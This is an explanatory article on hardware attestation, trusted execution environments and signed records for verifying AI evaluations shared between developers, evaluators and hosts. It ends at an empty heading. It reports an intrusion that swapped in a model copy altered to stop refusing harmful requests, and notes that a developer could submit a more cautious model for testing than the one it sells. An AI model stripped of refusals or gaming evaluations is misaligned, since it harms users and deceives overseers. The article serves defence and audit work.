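# Hardware attestation and AI passports for verifying AI computation shared between parties

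## Why several parties need proof of what a shared machine did

Hardware attestation uses evidence signed by a processor to show what software a distant computer is running. Organisations use it when they run jobs on machines they neither own nor fully trust. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. In artificial intelligence (AI), the need usually arises because several parties each bring something secret to one computation, such as a private model and private data. Some of them also want a lasting record of the job. A signed, checkable record of a model or job is called an AI passport. Regulators, and states that distrust each other, similarly want to check what someone else's AI hardware did without seeing everything on it.

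### Three parties and one test

Testing an AI model can involve three organisations. A developer owns the model and guards its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the model. A research institute has written the test questions and keeps them secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them, and the score then measures what the model has memorised. A host owns the servers on which the test will run. The developer and the institute will not send each other the weights or the questions, and neither wants the host to keep a copy of anything.

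| Party | Brings | Must not learn | Wants proof that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights | The questions | Only the agreed test code touched the weights, and only the agreed results left the machine |
| Institute | The questions | The weights | The developer's real product answered every question, and nobody changed the score |
| Host | The servers | The weights, the questions and the model's replies | The job on its machines was the one the other two approved |

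Between them, the parties want proof of which model ran, on which data and code, on what kind of machine, and where. A developer could submit a more cautious model for testing than the one it sells. A test program that can score the model could also copy its weights off the machine. The kind of machine matters because only certain chips have the protections the parties rely on, and software can imitate a chip. Location matters mostly for legal reasons, since an export licence may restrict the weights to one country and a data-protection law may restrict the test data to another.

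The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a general problem that arises in outside testing whenever one side needs information that the other has reason to withhold. Until recently, according to Google DeepMind (2026), either the evaluators had to hand over their prompts or the company had to hand over its weights. Google DeepMind and its partners tried to avoid both by running a "double-blind" evaluation inside a TEE (many sources call it an enclave). AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

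Unlike the three-party case, the pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the developer and the host belonged to the same company and the host had a strong reason to help the developer. An earlier, smaller trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, came no closer to the three-party case. Staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part, but an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own, so no valuable weights were at risk.

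### What a contract leaves open

The three parties could sign a contract in which the host promises not to look at anything, the developer promises to load the right model, and whoever breaks a promise pays damages. Commercial AI hosting already relies on such promises. For example, under a setting called Zero Data Retention, the host promises never to store a customer's prompts.

In 2026 the security company Dragos tested how well such promises hold. It sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are unique links and login keys whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and services that ignored the Zero Data Retention setting. None of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in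 AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many such providers, dropped three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

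A customer can claim damages only if somebody notices the breach, and here the hosts themselves had noticed nothing. Some of the people reading the prompts also had no contract with the customer. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one router had been forwarding part of its traffic to a marketplace of cheap sellers without telling customers, and that some of those sellers logged whatever passed through. Other leaks involved no intruder. Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links planted in over half of the test prompts that its models received. For prompts flagged against data collection or retention, the share was roughly two in three, according to The Hacker News.

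These figures probably understate the copying, since canaries detect only readers who open a planted link. A developer that secretly obtained the institute's questions and trained on them would not need to open one. Compensation would repair little of the harm, because the institute would still have to write a new test, and a copied file of weights could not be made secret again.

Theft is one problem, and another is that a contract cannot show which model answered. Between 8 and 10 November 2026, an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a public copy that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports the company's own tests of the altered copy. The copy's scores on two capability tests, GPQA Diamond and τ-bench, were unchanged.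 Refusals fell from 98 to 1 on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and from 198 to 0 on the 240 in HarmBench.

If the research institute had been in the position of Prime Intellect's customers and tested only ability, it would have certified a model that the developer never supplied, without noticing. A safety test would have led it to publish a terrible score for the wrong model. The developer would have protested, and neither could have proved anything, even though the host was honest and had broken no promise on purpose.

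### Structured transparency

The three parties want what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls "structured transparency", a system that enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. Such a system lets the parties check agreed facts while everything else stays hidden. The idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot gives the public a true count without exposing anyone's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing what is in it.

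Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to a few problems. Whoever receives information can copy it, and the giver then has no technical control over its use. It is also often hard to disclose one fact without disclosing others. A driver's licence that proves a person's age also shows their address, and a full log that proves the institute's score is genuine would also reveal the questions. The usual remedy is an auditor who sees everything and reports only the conclusion, but then someone has to watch the auditor, who now knows more than any of the parties did. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI and suggests that small organisations could audit information they never see.

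The framework has five components, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with a letter.

- Input privacy is the envelope. The host processes the weights and the questions without being able to read them.
- Output privacy means leaving out of the letter whatever the recipient should not infer. If the developer receives a result for each question, it may work out what the test covers; if the institute receives every reply in full, it could use them to train an imitation of the model.
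- Input verification is the signature. The institute can confirm that the weights came from the developer and are the right ones.
- Output verification is the wax seal. Both can confirm that the score came from the agreed code, run on the agreed inputs.
- Flow governance is a safe that only the intended recipient can open. In the three-party case it settles who may change the job, for example by letting no new test code run until both the developer and the institute have approved it.

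A protected chip can help with most of these, but not with output privacy. If the approved code prints the questions, the chip will run it anyway. The parties have to agree beforehand on what the code may output, and check the code against that agreement. Trask and colleagues deliberately leave it to the people involved to decide which flows of information are good, and their framework covers only how to enforce those decisions.

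### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Verification uses a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. So the developer can publish the hash of its weights, H(weights), without publishing the weights, and anyone can later check whether the file that ran has the same hash. A chip's hash of the software or data loaded into a TEE is called a measurement.

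A hash hides its input only if outsiders cannot guess that input. If the institute published the hash of a single yes-or-no answer, the developer could hash both possible answers and see which one matched. To prevent this, the institute can hash the secret x together with a long random number r, giving H(r, x), and keep r private until it reveals x.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature s = Sign(private key, m) on a message m, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, s), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. A valid signature does not prove that the message is true, since a dishonest host can sign the statement "the correct model ran" as easily as an honest one. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell gives the example of asking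 a colleague to run a program inside a TEE. The colleague later reports having done so, but Bursell used a TEE because he did not trust the colleague, so he cannot rely on the colleague's word. The signing key therefore has to be kept in the chip, where the host cannot access it.

The institute needs a way to tell a real chip's public key from one the host made up, and certificates provide it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and certificates link into a chain. The chip maker's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the key in the individual chip. The institute checks each signature in turn until it reaches the root key, which it knows from the maker. It still has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA instead of the host, but the chip maker has less at stake in this particular test.

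A cheating host could still run the right model on Monday, save the chip's signed answer, then load a different model on Tuesday and send the saved answer again. Its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the institute sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request, and the chip signs the nonce together with the measurement, producing s = Sign(chip key, nonce, measurement). Monday's answer contains Monday's nonce, so it fails the check on Tuesday. The nonce shows only that the answer is fresh, and someone could change the model an hour later unless the measurement or the design of the system rules that out.

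Secrecy requires encrypting data at rest on a disk, in transit over the network, and in use while a program is working on them. The first two have long been routine. Encryption in use is much harder because an ordinary program needs readable data in memory, and the host's administrators control the memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how a TEE deals with this by having the processor encrypt data before storing them in memory and decrypt them only when a computation needs them. Encryption in transit is not enough because it ordinarily ends when the data reach the provider. In the largest breach in the Dragos study, the thief had copied even requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, which indicates, The Hacker News reports, that the copying took place where traffic first arrived.

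### TEEs compared with purely cryptographic methods

A TEE is one of several ways to compute on hidden data, and the others don't need a trusted chip. In secure multi-party computation, several machines each hold a random-looking share of every secret and compute the result together. The parties must trust that not enough of the machines' owners will collude to reconstruct the secrets. Homomorphic encryption lets a host compute directly on encrypted data. The parties must trust the mathematics and whoever holds the decryption key, and the encryption alone does not show that the host ran the right program. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secrets in it, but whoever constructs the proof normally has to see those secrets. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses such proofs to let a developer support claims about a model's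 performance without disclosing its weights. In the three-party case, this would protect the developer's weights, but the developer would need the institute's questions to run the test.

In practice, these methods differ from TEEs in their overhead. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but sends many more messages between the machines. Their comparison gives little indication of the overhead for a model of today's size, but a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces, and both methods add work to a great many of them. Constructing a zero-knowledge proof also takes far more work than the computation it covers. A TEE runs ordinary code on a fast processor, and both evaluation pilots used one.

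To get that speed, users must trust more things: the chip, its maker, and every program inside the protected area. In November 2026 an intruder broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private AI computing based on TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models. A TEE can keep the machine's owner out of a program's memory, but it doesn't fix flaws in the program itself. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) adds that one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based service.

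## How trusted execution environments hide data and weights from the machine's owner

In an AI server, the central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs, while graphics processing units (GPUs) do nearly all of a model's arithmetic. The server's owner normally controls both, so a TEE for AI has to cover the CPU, the GPUs and the links between them.

The CPU's part of the protection is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one server. The hypervisor can normally read everything in a virtual machine's memory, but the CPU blocks that access if the virtual machine is confidential.

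### One batch of questions, from disk to GPU and back

Suppose the host's disk stores the institute's questions and the developer's weights, each encrypted by its owner. The host can copy or delete both files but can't read them, because neither owner releases its key until the machine has passed a check.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of confidential GPUs on Google Cloud, compares two ways to keep the key in the meantime. An outside key broker can hold it and refuse to release it again, which would let the institute withdraw from the test, but the job cannot start if the broker is offline. The virtual machine can instead generate the key and lock it to its own measured software. It then needs no outside connection, but nobody can revoke the key, even after a break-in.

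Once the virtual machine has the keys, it decrypts the files and puts the contents in its own memory. The CPU encrypts that memory, and neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system ever has the key (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The questions are readable inside the CPU while a program works on them, but the CPU's access checks stop the host's software from reading them there.

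The batch must then reach the GPU, which can't read the virtual machine's private memory either. It therefore passes through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU's driver, a program inside the virtual machine, encrypts the batch before placing it there, and the GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the encryption, a standard scheme, AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys. It mixes a changing number into every message, so the same question sent twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts. It also attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends count the messages, so if the host resends an old one, it fails the check because the count has changed. The host can still see the size and timing of each transfer.

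The weights and questions are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a firewall rather than encryption protects them there by blocking outside access. That paper relies on a detailed reconstruction of NVIDIA's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also shows this memory as unencrypted, though Asad and Grunseid describe the weights and questions as encrypted there too. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, where tapping a connection is much harder than on a cable or a slot.

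The model's replies take the same route in reverse. The GPU encrypts them, the virtual machine collects them from the bounce buffer and decrypts them, and the test code computes the score. The virtual machine then encrypts the approved results for the parties allowed to receive them.

### From single programs to whole virtual machines

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Designers of TEEs have had to choose between keeping it small and making the TEE easy to use.

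Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, protects part of a single program in an enclave. The operating system and hypervisor stay outside the enclave, so users have to trust little beyond the CPU and the enclave's own code. However, developers had to split their programs in two, and early enclaves shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far less than a language model's weights take up.

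Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside without a rewrite. In TDX, Intel software called the TDX module runs in a reserved mode of the CPU and controls how the hypervisor interacts with the virtual machine. AMD uses a small security processor on the same chip to manage the encryption keys, and a hardware-checked table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The table stops a hypervisor from secretly swapping one page for another. NVIDIA accepts AMD's older SEV with its GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP to guard against such swaps.

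Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a different approach with Nitro Enclaves, which are stripped-down virtual machines that AWS's hypervisor carves out of a customer's existing one. An enclave has no disk, network connection or login, only a local channel to the virtual machine it came from. This protects a company's secrets from its own administrators. It does less for someone who distrusts AWS, since AWS owns the servers, wrote the hypervisor and signs the attestation evidence. Nitro Enclaves also launched without GPU support, which rules out the original design for large models.

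| Technology | Protects | Trusted computing base | Stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | CPU and its microcode, a few Intel enclaves, the enclave's code | The rest of the program, operating system, hypervisor |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | CPU and its microcode, TDX module, Intel's signing enclave, everything in the virtual machine | Hypervisor, host's operating system |
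| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | CPU and its microcode, security processor's firmware, everything in the virtual machine | Hypervisor, host's operating system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A stripped-down virtual machine | AWS's hardware and hypervisor, everything in the enclave | The customer's main virtual machine and its administrators |

The virtual machine contains start-up firmware, an operating system, drivers, and the program that runs the model. The intruder at NEAR AI got in through this last kind of program. TDX has not completely replaced SGX. CENSUS explains that a TDX virtual machine cannot sign its own quote, the statement of its measurements that outsiders check, so an SGX enclave outside the virtual machine signs it.

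CENSUS tested how much of this base an outsider can inspect. In early 2025 it rented early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its engineers rebuilt Intel's signing enclave from the published source code and got the same hash as Intel's copy. They found no tools to do this for the TDX module, so a customer could see the module's hash in the quote but could not link it to any source code. Google provided a way to check the virtual machine's start-up firmware but did not provide its source code. The developer and the institute could therefore have confirmed that the expected firmware was running without knowing everything it did.

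CENSUS also points out that Intel can derive the private keys that certify each machine's quotes, so Intel could in principle make a forged quote pass. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a state that distrusts the United States might think it more likely.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

Protecting the CPU is of little use if the machine's owner can still read data and weights on the GPU. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin.

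NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to it. When the GPU starts, a process called secure boot checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset, so a host can't simply install firmware that copies out the weights.

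Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read. They derive further keys from that secret. CENSUS counted 112 slots for these keys in the driver, 44 of them in use, with separate keys for each direction and for different kinds of traffic. The GPU then goes through attestation, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that programs may run on it only after that succeeds. CENSUS found that the virtual machine had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state after every reboot, and that the GPU's attestation report did not record this state.

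Confidential mode also restricts other ways of getting at the data. Data-centre servers contain a small maintenance computer that lets technicians control almost everything, but confidential mode allows it to read only basic health information from the GPU. The mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, because detailed timings could reveal something about the data. The host can still cut the power, but the keys are erased when the GPU resets. NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover this kind of denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks.

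CENSUS notes that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange and expose everything that crosses the bounce buffer. The developer therefore also needs evidence from the CPU's side that the virtual machine contains the right driver. Gu and colleagues add that parts of NVIDIA's design are proprietary and some functions are undocumented, which limits what outside researchers can check.

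In the CENSUS tests, driver version 565, newer than the version 550 in NVIDIA's guide, crashed the virtual machine's operating system. The team also tried to split one H100 between several tenants using Multi-Instance GPU, but the machine reported the feature as unsupported. CENSUS did not establish whether Google's settings, the hardware or the driver was responsible.

### Jobs that need several GPUs

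Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so several GPUs each hold a part and exchange partial results over fast links called NVLink. Confidential mode is no longer limited to one GPU. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the support list for its confidential-container software, includes multi-GPU use of the H100, H200 and B200. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds the B300.

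| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs, all assigned to one virtual machine | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

Hopper's version, called Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, so the guarantee depends on nobody tapping the links. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, though the feature arrived some time after the chips did. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, someone replied that B200 customers should wait for a later release, and a customer later reported that eight-GPU systems worked with driver version 590.

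Encrypted links also let tenants who distrust each other share a Blackwell server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server. Each had two GPUs and could detect only those two. NVIDIA's container software, however, requires all of a server's GPUs to go to one virtual machine. Yin and Wang also note that a program on the host sets up the switches, and a tenant cannot verify that program or the routes it has chosen. The tenant therefore has to trust the host for routing, though encryption should limit what a wrongly routed message reveals.

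NVIDIA's product page describes the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one security domain. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across an entire rack, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. NVIDIA promises speed close to that of an unprotected rack, but its product page gives no Rubin measurements, and *Supported Platforms* does not yet list Rubin. A buyer can therefore rely on independent tests for groups of up to eight GPUs, but mainly on NVIDIA's claims for a full rack.

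On the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid used, confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the usual way for GPUs in different machines to exchange data directly. Data sent between servers must instead pass through the CPUs and bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. The largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs, so results from a single server don't reliably show how much protection would slow them.

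### Why moving data costs more than computing on them

The arithmetic loses almost no speed. Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. The delays come from data and commands moving into and out of the GPU.

A GPU waits for the CPU to launch each piece of work. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can require hundreds of launches. Asad and Grunseid measured a launch on a B200 at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because every command now has to cross an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds or so are the same however much work the launch starts, which gives a simple estimate:

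extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

They checked this with the model Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, answering eight requests at once. Protection reduced output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces one token per request, so the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. The formula predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds for the roughly 185 launches the software made per step.

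By this estimate, the fixed delay is a smaller share of each step when the batch is larger, because a larger batch needs more arithmetic but about the same number of launches. Asad and Grunseid expect the share to fall from 50% to about 15% at the batch sizes that commercial services use. Software can also reduce the number of launches by recording a sequence of them and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without such a recording and 1.04 times as long with it.

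A different delay occurs at the end of each step, when the CPU copies the new tokens from the GPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step while this copy is running. In confidential mode, the CPU program must wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. The copy is only a few bytes, but the wait reduced throughput by 39% on Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid then moved the wait to a background thread and made some smaller fixes. With these changes, Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, lost less than 1% of its throughput.

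Yin and Wang recovered part of the lost throughput by changing one setting. With Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests, throughput was 4,522 tokens per second without protection and 3,550 with it. Turning off the software's attempt to overlap copying and computing raised the protected figure to 4,104. The overlap is normally on by default because it makes the model faster on unprotected GPUs.

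### Measured slowdowns

The table converts published results to lost throughput. "Unmodified" means that nobody had adapted the software that runs the model to confidential mode.

| Model and software | Hardware | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once | 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
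| Qwen3.6-27B, unmodified | 1 B300 | 128 requests | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| Kimi K2.6, unmodified | 8 B300 | 1 request, short prompt | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6, unmodified | 8 B300 | 32 requests, long prompts | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Qwen3.5-397B, adapted | B300 server | 4 to 256 requests | 1% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted | 8 B200 | 32 requests, 2,048-token replies | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
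| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted | 8 B200 | 32 requests, 256-token replies | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 B200 | 16-bit arithmetic | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | Standard recipe | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning all of Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | Standard recipe | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B with LoRA | 8 H200 | Standard recipe | 32% | Verma and Drean |

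Not all results for Hopper are better. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users of a single H100 waited about 21% longer for replies from Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% longer for replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance. Its own test of Qwen3.5-397B reached that level only at some loads, and the worst result was 92.5%, with 128 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Yin and Wang's employer, Phala, and Verma and Drean's, Tinfoil, sell services that run on those chips. All of them therefore have reasons to want small losses, which makes the large losses Verma and Drean report more credible. Most of the numbers also come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that shrank to 2% after they restarted the machine properly, so differences of a few percentage points between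 rows mean little. The gap between adapted and unmodified software is much larger, appears in several of these studies, and has a plausible explanation.

### Extra costs with several GPUs

GPUs that share a model exchange partial results after every layer, and confidential mode slows each exchange. Asad and Grunseid found that it cut the bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Splitting a model across more GPUs requires more of these exchanges. For MiniMax-M2.7, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the throughput loss from confidential mode to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. The slowdown is greater for short replies because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a short reply adds little other work to spread that delay over.

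The sources disagree on the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to encryption of the links. Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 extra microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, which encrypts the links, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not. Since encryption can't explain the delay on Hopper, they suspect bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Their comparison is more informative, because Asad and Grunseid only switched the whole confidential mode on and off. Blackwell does have a handicap that Hopper doesn't, because in confidential mode the switches between its GPUs receive only ciphertext. The switches can't add up partial results passing through them, as they normally can, so the GPUs have to do the adding.

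Training needs many such exchanges. In Asad and Grunseid's test of the 41-billion-parameter model, a training step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24%, because the arithmetic took less time but the exchanges did not. Verma and Drean saw a similar effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Each step involves less computation, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

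The three-party test is a fairly easy case. The institute can submit its questions in large batches because nobody is waiting for an individual answer, and the weights have to cross the bounce buffer only once. Loading them can still be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a protected B300 with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to use several encrypted channels in parallel.

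Better hardware could remove the bounce buffer. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU join the virtual machine's protected area, and the connection itself encrypts the traffic. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell GPUs support TDISP, but only with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Asad and Grunseid's 2026 servers did not yet have that support.

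## How remote attestation proves what software is running

A TEE protects the institute's questions only if the host has switched the protection on and loaded the agreed software. The institute cannot inspect the server in person, so it uses remote attestation, which means getting a quote from the chip and having it checked before sending its questions. The institute is the relying party because it acts on the result. The attestation verifier is the person or service that checks the quote, and can be the institute's own software or an outside company.

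### One attestation, step by step

1. As the virtual machine starts, the chip measures the first software that loads, and each piece of software then measures the next before starting it. The results go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition follows the rule new value = H(old value, H(component)), so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
2. The institute sends a nonce.
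3. A program in the virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives the chip the nonce and a hash of the public key.
4. The chip signs all of this together: quote = Sign(chip key, measurements, nonce, H(public key)).
5. The attestation verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the chip maker's root key. It then checks that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off, that the measurements match the expected values, and that the nonce is the one the institute sent.
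6. The institute confirms that the public key it received has the hash in the quote, and encrypts its questions with that key.

AMD's and Intel's chips give the virtual machine only one free field in the quote, so the virtual machine usually fills it with a single hash of the nonce and the key.

### What goes wrong when an element is missing

Without the chip's signature, the host could forge the whole quote. The other elements are easier to overlook. Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, inside TEEs so that Meta cannot read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several came from gaps in the quote or in how the client checked it, and Meta fixed the ones described here.

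A quote without measurements would prove only that a genuine chip had signed something, and the host could run any program. Leaving out part of what the machine loads has a similar effect. WhatsApp's system read a settings file after the chip had taken its measurements, so an insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded malicious code at start-up without changing the quote. The measurements also left out the tables that the hypervisor uses to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device there and used it to read protected memory.

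Without a nonce, an old quote can be reused indefinitely. An attacker who broke into one of Meta's TEEs once could have saved its quote and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by including in each quote a random number that the client generates for each connection.

The hash of the public key in the quote prevents a man-in-the-middle attack by the host. Without it, the host could forward a genuine quote from a genuine TEE but substitute its own public key. Every check on the quote would succeed, and the institute would encrypt its questions with the host's key, allowing the host to read them.

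The firmware version needs a separate check because the firmware itself reports it. WhatsApp's client accepted the version given in the quote, so firmware with a known flaw could have reported the repaired version's number. AMD's chips derive the signing key partly from the firmware version, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the version. The client now compares the reported version with the certificate, which old firmware cannot forge. None of these checks protects against someone who has stolen the chip's signing key, because that person can sign a valid quote for any software.

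Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the main checks on an emulated security chip. One register held a stand-in for a model's hash, and the free field covered a nonce and a result's hash. The quote passed when everything was in order and failed when Sokolov changed the model's hash, answered a new nonce with an old quote, or attached a forged result to a genuine quote. Because the chip was emulated, the test supports the logic of the checks but provides no evidence about the security of any hardware.

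Sokolov also points out that many systems do not measure the model. A quote that covered only the program running the model would not have revealed the altered copy of DeepSeek at Prime Intellect, because that program can load either copy. The developer and the institute therefore need either measurements that include the hash of the weights, or a measured program that contains the expected hash and loads only weights that match it.

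Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, also notes that evidence from the start of a connection describes the machine only at that moment. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in a running program, as happened at NEAR AI, doesn't have to change anything the chip measured at start-up. The relying party can ask for new quotes during a long job to shorten the time a change might go unnoticed. But a machine can change just after any check, and Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees every later change will follow an agreed policy.

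### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for remote attestation in RFC 9334. The document is "informational", so nobody has to comply with it, but most later work uses its terms.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The host's server, with its CPU and GPUs |
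| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever publishes the hashes of the approved software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The parties' own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer and the institute, each for itself |

One organisation can fill several roles, but the arrangement fails if the host controls the attestation verifier that the others rely on, because the host could then approve its own machine.

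RFC 9334 describes three ways to show that evidence is fresh. The relying party can send a nonce, or the attester can add a timestamp from a clock that both sides trust. The third way uses an epoch identifier, a value that a trusted party sends out periodically. Evidence that contains the latest value cannot be older than that value.

Chip makers still use their own evidence formats, so an attestation verifier has to support each one. According to Sokolov, the IETF has a proposed standard for the tokens that carry evidence and results (RFC 9711, from 2025), but the vocabulary for the results is still in draft.

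### Background checks and passports

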